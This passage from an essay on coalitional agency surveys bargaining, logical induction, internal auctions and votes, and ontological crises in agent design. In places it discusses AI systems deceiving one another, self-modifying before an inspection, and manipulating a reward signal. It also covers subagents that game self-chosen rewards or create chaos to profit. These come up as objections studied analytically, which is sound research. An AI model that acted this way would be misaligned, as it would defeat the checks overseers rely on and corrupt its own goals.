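Several people who replied to Ngo defended the standard answer without Harsanyi's assumption that the group is a maximiser, and argued from efficiency instead. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for one party without being worse for another, and the set of all such outcomes is the Pareto frontier. One commenter argued that two merging AI systems would want to reach the frontier, since otherwise some other merger would benefit both. The commenter added that the systems may bargain over which point on the frontier to choose, but the merged system will be an expected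 utility maximiser whichever point they choose.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. We can plot each policy as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The parties can choose between policies at random, so every point on a straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. This makes the region of achievable points convex, so at any point on its outer edge we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

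Where the frontier curves, the weights usually determine a single compromise. If each additional cake adds less to a person's utility than the one before, equal weights lead to an even split, because moving a cake from the person with more to the person with fewer raises the total. In Ngo's case, linear utilities make the frontier a straight line, and equal weights don't determine a single compromise because every point on the line has the same total. For a straight stretch, the commenter suggests tossing a coin first and then building a maximiser that favours the winner.

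Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a doctoral student in computer science, asked why the parties wouldn't build the agent that is indifferent along the flat stretch. The commenter replied that he isn't indifferent between getting everything himself and Bob getting everything, and would insist on a particular point, such as an even chance.

Another commenter thought that Ngo's example failed to take linear utility seriously. Someone whose utility is linear in cake will gladly trade cakes they are sure to get for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as many. Suppose Alice and Bob could each make ten cakes alone. If they pool their resources, they can make 22 cakes for whichever of them is the one whose cakes turn out to take fewer resources, and each is equally likely to be that person. An agent that gives that person all the cakes gives each of them an expected 11 cakes, so both should sign the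 agreement even though one of them will end up with nothing.

This also clarifies the dispute over independence. In the example of the married couple, the product rule gives the same choice as a weighted sum in which each person's weight is one divided by their expected utility. If California is impossible, Alice's weight is 1.5 times Bob's, which isn't enough to make the couple choose Atlanta. If California has an 80% chance, Bob's expected utility is much higher, and Alice's weight is about 3.7 times his. A couple who fixed the weights from the 80% case when they made their plan would then act as an ordinary expected utility maximiser that ranks California first, Atlanta second and Boston third. The violation of independence appears only when we compare bargains made under different prospects, so the agent that results from any one bargain satisfies independence even though the bargaining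 rule can violate it.

### Outcomes and the mechanisms that reach them

Ngo accepted most of these points, but answered that the argument fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. If the division depends on how costly each person's cakes are, both have a reason to lie about the costs, or to deceive themselves about them. Whoever learns that no more cakes are coming has a reason to break the agreement. Outsiders can also interfere. For example, one of Alice's allies might offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and it is unclear whether the merged agent should then spend Bob's share of the resources on pies for her. Ngo thinks such problems are signs that expected utility theory is missing something, though the theory treats them as messy details.

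Sudhir objected that this confuses an outcome with the mechanism for reaching it. Nobody who recommends maximising a weighted sum of utilities proposes to do it by asking people for their utilities and believing the answers. Under certain assumptions, markets reach a Pareto optimal outcome without anyone reporting their utilities. Sudhir's *Total utilitarianism is fine* offers two ways to interpret a group as a single agent: it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, or no other action would be better for all its members. A group that meets the first condition with positive weights also meets the second.

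Sudhir also criticised Ngo's claim that coalitional agents are incentive-compatible procedures, meaning that each participant does best by reporting honestly and following the rules. He argued that this description excludes hardly anything, because by the revelation principle we can make any procedure incentive-compatible by building the participants' strategies into it. For example, if Bob always reports double his true costs, a new procedure could ask for his true costs and double them for him.

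Sudhir is right that Harsanyi's theorem concerns outcomes, and that a bad mechanism for reaching an outcome doesn't refute it. But the market result assumes perfect competition, no transaction costs and no private information, and Ngo is worried about private information. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that parties with private information can't count on reaching the frontier, so the argument that they will become a maximiser loses its main premise. Sudhir himself suggests that such frictions make a coalition less of an agent.

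### When the parties have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. If their probabilities differ, maximizing a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can leave both parties worse off than they need to be.

In Critch's example, two people own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each has a utility of 20 for half the cake and 30 for all of it. One is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the other is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to the first person when it sees red and to the second when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot with fixed weights cannot match this bet, because whatever the weights are, at least one person expects 20 or less.

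Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy has to do two things. It must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and it must change the weights as evidence comes in. Each party's original weight is multiplied by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has observed:

new weight of party j ∝ wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations).

Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and the first gives rain a 90% chance while the second gives it 30%. If it rains, their weights are in the ratio 0.45 to 0.15, or 75% to 25%.

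| | First party's weight | Second party's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast is tested | 50% | 50% |
| After rain | 75% | 25% |
| After a dry day | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Both parties like this arrangement in advance because each expects, by its own forecast, an average weight of 68.75%. For the first party, the Calculation is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 12.5%. They are betting influence over the machine as people bet money. If they agreed about the chance of rain, the weights would never change, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

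The resulting agent still maximises expected utility, but it behaves as though a hidden fact determined both how the world works and which party's goals are correct. It becomes more confident about that fact as it observes more. Critch calls the fact a fiction. He suggests that if a person works roughly like this, shifting weight between two outlooks might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

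Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach the first of two goals and believed that its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards the second goal but turned towards the first after eight moves. By then, the second party's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value. When the researchers put the agent in a world where moves could fail, its first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately dropped to zero.

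The experiment shows that the rule works as intended in one simple environment, where the researchers supplied both parties' beliefs. Desai and colleagues also estimated how well the losing party would expect to do at each step, given its own beliefs. That party expected to do well until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. The researchers note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

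The rule assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn from him before she bets against him. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information.

A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* was roughly right that the rule removes the problem of cheating because a party gains by supplying a model that predicts well, but a party can still gain slightly by exaggerating its beliefs. If the first party in the rain example claimed to be 100% certain of rain, its weight would be about 77% after rain and zero after a dry day. By its true beliefs, its average weight would be 69.2%, slightly more than it gets by being honest.

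### What makes a bargain hold

Agents can gain by lying even when they have the same beliefs. When dividing the ten cakes, Alice could claim that she would get four without an agreement, when she would really get two. If Bob believed her, the Nash solution would give her seven cakes instead of six. Critch lists such exaggeration among the problems that a complete theory of negotiation would have to solve.

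One commenter suggested that AI systems could avoid it through secure joint construction. Two systems would together monitor the construction of a new one, check its source code, and then give it their resources. Ngo replied that this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function that they can read and combine, which an uninterpretable neural network doesn't have. A system might also change itself before the inspection. For example, if it had threatened to become very angry unless it got more cake, it could modify itself so that it really would. The commenter thought that each system's training records might reveal its original goals. Ngo doubted this, because systems that are better at detecting deception will face others that are better at deceiving.

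Enforcement is hardest when one party can lose everything, as in a coin toss for all the cakes. The loser is in the same position as John after an unlucky draw in the pizza contract. People may also reject an efficient bargain because it is unfair. Another reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* observed that people often seem to prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto optimal one that favours the other side.

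Ngo's example of a procedure that avoids these problems is "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts the cake in two and Bob takes whichever piece he prefers. Neither has to report their utilities or trust the other's report. If Alice cuts two pieces that she values equally, she gets half the cake's value to her whichever piece Bob takes, and Bob gets at least half by his own valuation. The same rule works for a cake that neither of them had imagined when they agreed to it.

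The procedure isn't perfectly incentive-compatible or efficient, though. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half lemon. Alice values the chocolate half at 6 and the lemon half at 4, while Bob values them at 2 and 8. If Alice doesn't know Bob's tastes and cuts each flavour in half, both get 5, although dividing the cake by flavour would have given Alice 6 and Bob 8. If she does know his tastes, she can put all the chocolate and almost three-eighths of the lemon in one piece. Bob will take the other piece, which is worth just over 5 to him, and she will get almost 7.5. So cutting pieces she values equally is safe for Alice but not always her best choice.

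Most decisions are harder to divide than a cake, and the parties can't foresee them all. A bargain over outcomes would have to specify what to do in every possible situation, so Ngo expects realistic parties to bargain over ways of making decisions instead. For example, they could vote, let one member choose who decides, or make each member responsible for one kind of decision.

The last of these is common in marriages, and Ngo admits it can be wasteful. If a husband and wife each make some decisions without consulting the other, their actions may conflict, and the couple won't be on the Pareto frontier. They could reach it if one spouse made every decision and gave full weight to the other's interests. But the spouse without power would have to trust the other to keep doing so, and Ngo expects both would rather keep some power and accept the waste.

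## Markets, auctions and votes inside one agent

When a couple divide up their decisions, nothing in the arrangement corrects the resulting conflicts. An outsider can use a money pump to profit from such inconsistencies. Several researchers have designed systems in which the agent's own parts can profit instead. A part that spots an inconsistency earns money by trading on it, and its trades push the whole system towards consistency, which could unify the agent.

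### Betting on beliefs

The most fully developed of these designs comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which addresses what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory can't answer this, because it requires a reasoner to respect every logical connection, including undiscovered ones. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must already be certain of it. Anyone who has calculated the digit can win a sure bet against a reasoner who hasn't.

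Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and let traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the market if, judging by the theorems proved so far, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

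Suppose a program always outputs either 0 or 1 but takes years to run. The market prices "the output is 0" at 60 cents and "the output is 1" at 55 cents. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.15. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the trader will pay out $1 and keep 15 cents whatever the program does. If the market makes the same mistake about one program after another, the trader can repeat the sale each time an earlier program finishes, and its profits have no limit. If the prices had added to 90 cents, the trader could have bought both shares and gained 10 cents.

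The reasoner can learn from the trader without losing this money. Suppose the trader sells 0.15 shares of each statement when the prices add up to $1.15, 0.05 when they add up to $1.05, and none when they add up to $1. The algorithm looks for prices at which the trader makes no trades, which here means any pair that adds up to $1, such as 60 and 40 cents or 50 and 50 cents. Other traders' bets about the program can push the prices towards a particular pair. To handle many traders at once, the algorithm combines them into a single large trader and adds more of them to it every day.

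This works only if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, a statement might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If traders bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, no price would be stable. If they instead shifted gradually from buying to selling as the price rose, there would be a stable price at which they did neither.

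Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that produces theorems over time. Its beliefs have many of the properties that one would want:

- *They settle down.* If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 50, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 10 cents a share each time.
- *They become consistent.* In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability.
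- *They run ahead of proof.* The prices for the slow programs come to add up to about $1 long before the programs finish.
- *They reflect ignorance sensibly.* If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

All of this follows from the fact that efficient traders can't exploit the market, so it is the clearest case of consistency arising from competition among parts. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and convergence may be very slow. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It also makes no decisions, so it explains how an agent's beliefs could become unified, but not how its preferences could. The traders have no conflicting goals to reconcile, since each is a strategy whose success we measure in money.

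### Auctioning control

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It can draw on a list of hypotheses, each a rule that recommends an option and promises a specific reward for taking it.

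The agent is boundedly rational in their sense if it meets two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

(1/T) Σ (estimateₜ − rewardₜ) ≤ 0 as T → ∞.

It must also have a good reason for ignoring any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. The agent has to test such a hypothesis again and again by following its advice, and the hypothesis must fall further and further short of its promises:

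Σ (rewardₜ − promiseₜ) → −∞, where the sum covers only the tests.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its entire wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the resulting reward. Suppose hypothesis X promises 0.9 but recommends an option that yields 0.5, while Y promises 0.6 and recommends an option that yields 0.6. X starts with a wealth of 1.2, and Y has enough to cover its bids.

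| Round | X bids | Y bids | Winner | Reward | X's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | X | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Y | 0.6 | 0.5 |

X loses control after two rounds because it has paid more for control than its advice was worth. The auction also pays every hypothesis a small allowance so that each gets further chances. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but the amount each hypothesis receives over time grows without limit. If X's allowance in round n is 1/n, it will win about seven of the rounds from 1,001 to 2,000, and then only about seven of the next 2,000. The agent never stops testing X, but the share of its time spent on these tests shrinks towards zero.

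Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this auction satisfies both conditions and needs only slightly more computing power than the hypotheses. It needs the extra power so that no hypothesis can predict the agent's choice. Otherwise, a hypothesis could always recommend an option the agent won't choose and predict the maximum reward for it, and the agent would never test the hypothesis.

The main guarantee is that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that always yields at least some amount of reward, its long-run average reward will be at least that high. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts exactly the guaranteed amount. The option never yields less than predicted, so the agent can't keep estimating less than that amount, and since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must actually receive at least that much. An agent that could refuse a money pump and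 keep its money will therefore learn to do at least that well on average, though it may lose money while it learns.

A similar result covers gambles. Suppose the agent can take either a fixed payment or a bet that pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, which is 1 or 0. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to take the bet when the fixed payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above. More generally, when the average payoffs of gambles are easy to compute, the agent learns to do at least as well as the best gamble. In these cases it learns to choose like an expected utility maximiser without computing expected utilities for all its options.

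The theory doesn't explain how conflicting goals become one. All the hypotheses compete for the same reward, which comes from outside, so they disagree only about how to get it. The agent is also myopic, meaning it learns to choose whatever gives the most reward in the current round, even if this makes later rounds worse. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could have the consistency properties of a logical inductor.

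Their last theorem is more relevant to conflicting parts. It shows that when two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle into almost any pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. Each member of Atticus could guarantee itself 2 by keeping its veto, and both would get 3 if both lifted their vetoes. So two members of this kind could learn to lift their vetoes without a contract. But the theorem doesn't show that they are likely to cooperate this way, because it also allows patterns in which one member gets barely more than 2.

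### Economies that learned

Researchers had built systems whose parts bid long before these theorems. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces them to John Holland's bucket brigade of 1985. In Holland's system, simple agents bid for the right to act, and each winner paid its bid to the previous winner. An agent that helped bring about a later success could therefore earn a share of the reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber later required that no money appear or disappear in these payments.

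Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, added selection by removing agents that had gone broke and introducing new ones. Baum observed that an agent should ideally bid the total reward the system could expect if that agent acted now and the system acted as well as possible afterwards. If every agent bids this amount, the highest bidder is always the right one to act. But according to Chang and colleagues, nobody had proved that the way these systems adjusted their bids would serve the whole system's goal.

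Their own system uses a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single auction, a bidder can do no better than to bid its true value. Suppose a bidder values the right to act at 0.8. If the best rival bid is 0.6, any bid above 0.6 wins at a price of 0.6, so bidding less than 0.8 gains nothing. If the best rival bid is 0.9, the bidder could win only by paying 0.9, which is more than the right is worth to it.

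The auctions form a chain. The winner changes the state of the environment and sells the new state to the winner of the next auction, so its profit is

reward + discounted highest bid in the next auction − second-highest bid in this auction.

Suppose the only reward is 0.8 at the end of a task, and the system discounts each later step by 10%. The agent that takes the last step should bid 0.8, the one before it 0.72, and the one before that 0.648. Each agent needs to consider only its own profit in the current step, but the bids carry information about the final reward back to the first step.

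When Vickrey auctions form a chain, a seller can receive more than the buyer pays. If the two highest bids are 0.9 and 0.5, the seller receives 0.9 but the buyer pays only 0.5. A buyer could raise its bid without paying more, which would mislead earlier bidders about what the state is worth. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They prevent it by giving every agent a clone that can perform the same action. An agent and its clone place the same value on any given state, so if both bid honestly, the two highest bids are the same.

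They prove that honest bidding is then a Nash equilibrium: no agent gains by changing its bid if the others keep theirs. In this equilibrium, the whole system also acts optimally. But other equilibria may exist. Without clones, an agent that values a state at 1 could bid 100 while one that values it at 2 bids nothing. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to outbid it. The clones add competition that makes such results less likely, but the theorem doesn't show that learning agents will reach the honest equilibrium.

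The experiments tested this in small environments. In one, four actions gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the agents with clones learned bids closer to these values than agents under three other arrangements did. In another, the system had to move along a row of states to a reward of 0.8 at the end. Without clones, it failed to find the best policy. Agents that paid their own bids learned to bid almost nothing, because bidding less reduced what they paid. The most efficient learner combined clones with a rule that the seller receives only what the buyer pays.

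Chang and colleagues also compared the economy with a single learner. Each system had to open a red door and then reach a green goal, choosing among three pretrained skills. The economy needed less experience to learn the task, and it adapted significantly faster when the researchers moved the reward to a blue goal. The single learner had to change more of its network's weights, and by larger amounts, which the researchers describe as suggestive evidence that its parts depended more on one another.

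In a final task, the economy chose two of six transformations to turn and shift images of handwritten digits so that a fixed classifier could recognise them. It averaged 0.933 out of 1. These results show that separate bidders can learn to act as one system on simple problems. As in the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, the researchers supplied the reward the bidders competed for.

### Ngo's market, auction and vote

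Ngo's proposal also lets the parts decide what counts as a reward. His toy model combines a prediction market for beliefs, an auction for actions and an election for values, with the same traders taking part in all three. He calls the model messy and says that little in it is new.

Suppose the market gives a 40% chance that a café is closed, and one trader is sure it is. The trader buys ten shares for $4 and collects $10 when the agent finds the door locked. It can spend its $6 profit bidding to control what the agent does for the next ten minutes, or buying votes on which outcomes the agent should value. Traders that predict well therefore gain influence over the agent's goals, and they tend to vote for values stated in the concepts they already use.

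Ngo argues that a market suits predictions because a trader who expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by betting on any part of it. An auction suits actions because a trader who wants the plan to happen has to coordinate every part, and an auction can give it control over many actions at once. Values need a vote because, unlike predictions, they never turn out to be true or false, so bets on them could never be settled.

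Ngo suggests an auction like the one Oesterheld and colleagues designed, because a rational bidder will never bid more than the reward it expects. That prevents exaggeration, but a bidder that pays its own bid still has a reason to bid too little, as some agents in Chang's experiments did. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their construction would work just as well with a second-price auction, which suits strategic bidders better.

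For the vote, Ngo favours random-ballot voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for a parliament of moral theories. One ballot is drawn at random and decides the result, so each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the three founders each voted for a different city, each city would have a one-third chance. A voter who can't make deals has no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the result. The method also avoids Arrow's theorem, which shows that no deterministic way of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

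Traders can do better by making deals. Suppose two traders have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 7. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 5. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 7. But a trader that votes for its favourite while the other votes for the compromise expects 8.5. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so the deal needs some form of enforcement. Ngo expects such deals to build up into larger coalitions. He also points out that traders could start with extreme demands to win bigger concessions.

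The agent can then judge a plan by how closely the probabilities of its results match those set by the vote. If half the votes are for Alice getting all the cakes and half are for Bob, a coin toss between the two matches the vote exactly. The agent therefore prefers the toss to giving either person all the cakes for certain. Because it prefers the toss to both of its possible results, it isn't an expected utility maximiser.

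Finally, computation costs money, so traders that do similar calculations can save by merging. If two traders each pay $3 a day for the same weather forecast, a merged trader pays only once. Merging could do more than any other part of the model to turn many agents into one, but it is the least developed part. Ngo thinks merging would be very hard to analyse in general, because it depends on the traders' internal details.

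### What is proved and what is conjecture

Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that expected utility maximisers bargaining under ideal conditions over how to make decisions would often settle on a system like this one. If so, we could still describe the coalition as having beliefs (its market prices) and goals (the results of its votes).

| Part of the proposal | What has a proof | What is conjecture |
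|---|---|---|
| Betting on beliefs | Prices exist that no efficient trader can exploit | A realistic agent could come close to such prices in a useful time |
| Auctioning actions | An auction earns at least any identifiable guaranteed reward in the long run; with clones, ideal bids form an equilibrium | The auction still works when the traders also choose the rewards |
| Voting on values | A random ballot is honest if voters can't make deals | Deals among traders lead to stable and sensible values |
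| Merging traders | Nothing specific to this model | Similar traders merge and keep the abilities they had |
| Convergence | Efficient bargainers with different beliefs bet their influence on them | They would choose the whole combination |

The evidence for convergence is Critch's theorem, in which a party's weight rises when it predicts better than the other party. Ngo takes this as a sign that bargainers would normally arrive at some kind of prediction market. The theorem supports that part of the hypothesis, but it doesn't cover auctions or votes, and its agent combines values through a weighted sum of utilities, the method Ngo wants to replace. Ngo himself describes the work as vague and tentative.

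### Easy rewards, chaos and monopoly

The traders in Ngo's model both choose the rewards and compete for them. One commenter objected that a rich trader could vote for a reward that is very easy for it to get, and then collect it forever. Ngo replied that something like this does happen to people, for example when they join a cult and then look for evidence that the cult is right. He therefore thinks a model should make it unlikely but not impossible, and he described three forces that work against it:

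- If a reward is easy to get, other traders will also bid for the actions that produce it. The price of those actions will rise until little profit remains, unless only the rich trader can perform them.
- Votes could become more expensive as a trader buys more of them. Under quadratic voting, for example, n votes cost n² dollars, so a trader that spends 100 times as much gets only ten times as many votes.
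- Other traders can still earn money by making predictions. The rich trader could prevent this by keeping the agent in a dark room where nothing happens, but most traders would vote against that.

The commenter answered that a trader with most of the money could choose an easy task that everyone can do and keep outbidding the others. The only solutions he saw were to explore at random or give money to other traders, and he found both unsatisfying. Quadratic voting also has a weakness if traders can split up. A trader with $10,000 can buy 100 votes, but if it splits into 100 traders with $100 each, they can buy ten votes apiece, or 1,000 in total.

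The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues has a version of giving money to other traders, an allowance for each hypothesis. The allowance per round shrinks toward zero, but it provably ensures that every hypothesis is tested again and again. So regular subsidies may be less of a stopgap than the commenter thought. But the proof assumes that no hypothesis can change the reward. If a rich trader can vote for its own reward, it can deliver what it promises even when that reward is worthless to the others, so testing won't expose it.

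The same commenter thought that real learning requires a reward from outside the negotiation. Ngo would represent such a reward as a subsidy to certain traders. He suggests that in people, a simple part that detects social status receives such a subsidy. The subsidies would stop other traders from taking all the influence, but the agent's values would then come partly from whoever designs the subsidies.

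Another objection is that a trader could profit from chaos it creates. Suppose the agent can walk down any of 100 streets, and the market gives each a 1% chance. A trader secretly picks a street, buys shares in it at one cent each, then wins the auction for the agent's next action and sends it down that street. Each share pays $1, so the trader makes 99 cents a share from a useless prediction. Ngo's answers about easy rewards don't solve this problem, because the money comes from the prediction market, not the reward.

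The separate theories largely avoid this difficulty. A trader in a logical inductor can't change the digits of π, and a hypothesis in the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues gets no payment for making the others' predictions wrong. The problem arises because Ngo lets the same traders bet and act. Paying less for predictions about the agent's own behaviour would reduce the incentive, but an agent needs these predictions too.

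A third worry is that one trader could gain a monopoly. A commenter pointed out that information tends to be more valuable to those who already have a lot of it, so one trader might grow until the system no longer had many parts. That trader could then use its influence to manipulate how the others judge outcomes. Ngo concedes that no design can rule out every trap, because an agent may believe that exploring would be terrible and never find out that it is wrong.

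A monopoly would partly succeed at unifying an agent, since it would leave one set of beliefs and one set of goals. Ngo expects a milder version, in which simple traders gradually combine into a few large worldviews with opinions on everything. The commenter who raised the problem of easy rewards expects more separation, because traders who think about unrelated topics can save effort by working apart. The model allows both outcomes, depending on how hard it is to compute things and to merge.

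### Whether a coalition would remain one

A critic of coalitional agency doubts that all agents consist of cooperating subagents. Taken literally, the claim implies an endless division, since every subagent would need subagents of its own. The critic also notes that a simple chess engine pursues a goal effectively with one search procedure and one fixed way of scoring positions. Ngo answered that the division stops at agents with very narrow tasks. A subagent for picking up a cup might work for one second, with a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. He is willing to call such a part a utility maximiser, but not one whose goals extend across the world and far into the future.

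The critic also thinks coalitions are unstable, because the members could pick a leader at random, which would make the whole an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Ngo replied that a random leader is far from the Pareto frontier. This is true for the two traders with a compromise worth 7 to each, since a random leader would give each an expected 5. But random-ballot voting without deals also gives each an expected 5, because it amounts to choosing a random leader for each question. Ngo's coalition is better than a random dictatorship only if its members can make and keep deals.

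Another commenter questioned whether the parts are necessary, since a single agent could decide to consult others, real or imagined, and act as their coalition would want. It would then behave like a coalition without containing one. The unanimity committee has the same problem, because its members may exist only in the description. Ngo's model is more specific, with traders who have separate budgets and whose past profits determine their influence. To confirm the model, researchers would have to find something in a brain or a neural network that functions as the money.

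## How changed concepts revise preferences

Contracts, auctions and votes help the parts of an agent agree about options they can already describe. But an agent that learns may find that it described its options badly, and then it has to revise its preferences even if its parts had no quarrel. Discussions of changing preferences often run together three kinds of revision. Suppose a woman gives money to conservation projects. Her preferences could change in any of these ways:

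- *Filling a gap.* She has a preferential gap between restoring a marsh and restoring a reef. She then decides that she will always choose the reef.
- *Reversing a preference.* She used to prefer funding zoos to funding wildlife reserves, and now she prefers reserves.
- *Restating a preference.* She has always wanted to protect fish, and she counted whales as fish. When she learns that whales are mammals, she has to work out whether she wanted to protect fish in the biologist's sense or animals that live in the sea.

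Filling the gap leaves all her earlier preferences unchanged. Reversing a preference makes her choose what she used to consider worse, unless she has only changed her mind about means. For example, if she switched to reserves because she learned that they save more animals per dollar, she still wants what she wanted before. When she restates a preference, her earlier preferences may not determine whether the new version is better or worse.

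The pressures of exploitation and bargaining can explain filled gaps and reversals without any new concepts. Restated preferences come from learning.

### Why learning changes goals

Expected utility theory separates beliefs from goals, so new information changes an agent's probabilities but not its utilities. This works as long as the list of possible outcomes stays the same, but real agents use the same concepts to form beliefs and to set goals. For example, a donor may use the concept "fish" both to predict what lives in a bay and to say what she wants to protect there. If a biology lesson changes that concept, it changes both her predictions and what she wants to protect.

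Ngo builds on this overlap in *On Goal-Models* (2026), where he suggests that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea inchoate, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is.

Goals can also change concepts. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) criticises standard models of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, because they typically give the agent only one way to represent its situation. Animals probably use several, arranged in a hierarchy, and the distinctions they draw depend on their goals. An angler and a biologist, for example, may classify the living things in the same bay differently.

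Designers can avoid the problem by defining goals in terms of sensory inputs, which stay the same when the agent's theory of the world changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. But *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) argues that designers care about changes in the world, that the signal is only a proxy for those changes, and that the agent may try to manipulate it.

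### Translating a goal into new concepts

An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to represent the world and state its preferences. De Blanc says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its old goal may not be well-defined in the new one. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't fundamental, its goal no longer specifies which states to aim for.

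His solution is to map each new state back to the old ones. The map can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to several old states with different probabilities. The new state then inherits the average of their utilities:

U(new state) = Σ P(old state | new state) × U(old state).

Suppose a room-heating agent once distinguished only "warm", with a utility of 1, and "cold", with a utility of 0. It now distinguishes three temperatures, which are 90%, 50% and 10% likely to count as warm. They inherit utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the agent aims for the highest temperature.

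The percentages above depend on which sign of a warm room the agent uses. Suppose the old model had two: a light on the thermostat came on, and people stayed in the room. If the agent goes by the light, it gets those percentages. If it goes by whether people stay, it gets different ones, because people leave when the room is too hot.

| New state | Utility if "warm" means the light is on | Utility if "warm" means people stay |
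|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the second map, the agent should aim for the medium temperature. Both maps are reasonable readings of "warm", and the old utility function doesn't favour either because the two signs had always occurred together.

The translation also needs utilities, not just a ranking. Suppose the old model had a third state, "mild", ranked between warm and cold. One new state is equally likely to be warm or cold, and another is certainly mild. Which is better depends on whether the utility of mild was above 0.5, the average for warm and cold. An agent that had only ranked the old states couldn't compare these new ones, so learning would make its previously complete preferences incomplete.

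De Blanc's method chooses the map based only on how the two models work, not on what their states are called. It searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that lets each model simulate the other. To test a pair, one translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. This result should match the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. De Blanc chooses the maps that minimize the total mismatch, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.

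He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at either end, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end, though one could perhaps argue that it should stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected.

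De Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them step by step, and settled on different answers in different runs. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the new middle position corresponded about equally to the two old middle positions. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1 and the other positions got 0, as intuition suggests.

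The result is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right end, the same map would give that position a utility of 1 in the new corridor, but it would also give the middle position about 0.5. De Blanc writes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, which is roughly true when starting from the old corridor. But a translation that starts from the middle of the new corridor returns there only 28% of the time, because the old model has no middle position.

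De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and becomes impractical to compute when there are many. It would also not settle what the heating agent should do. A designer could make the agent choose between the thermostat light and the people by weighting one kind of prediction more heavily, but that weight would then determine what the agent wants.

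### One general value in place of many

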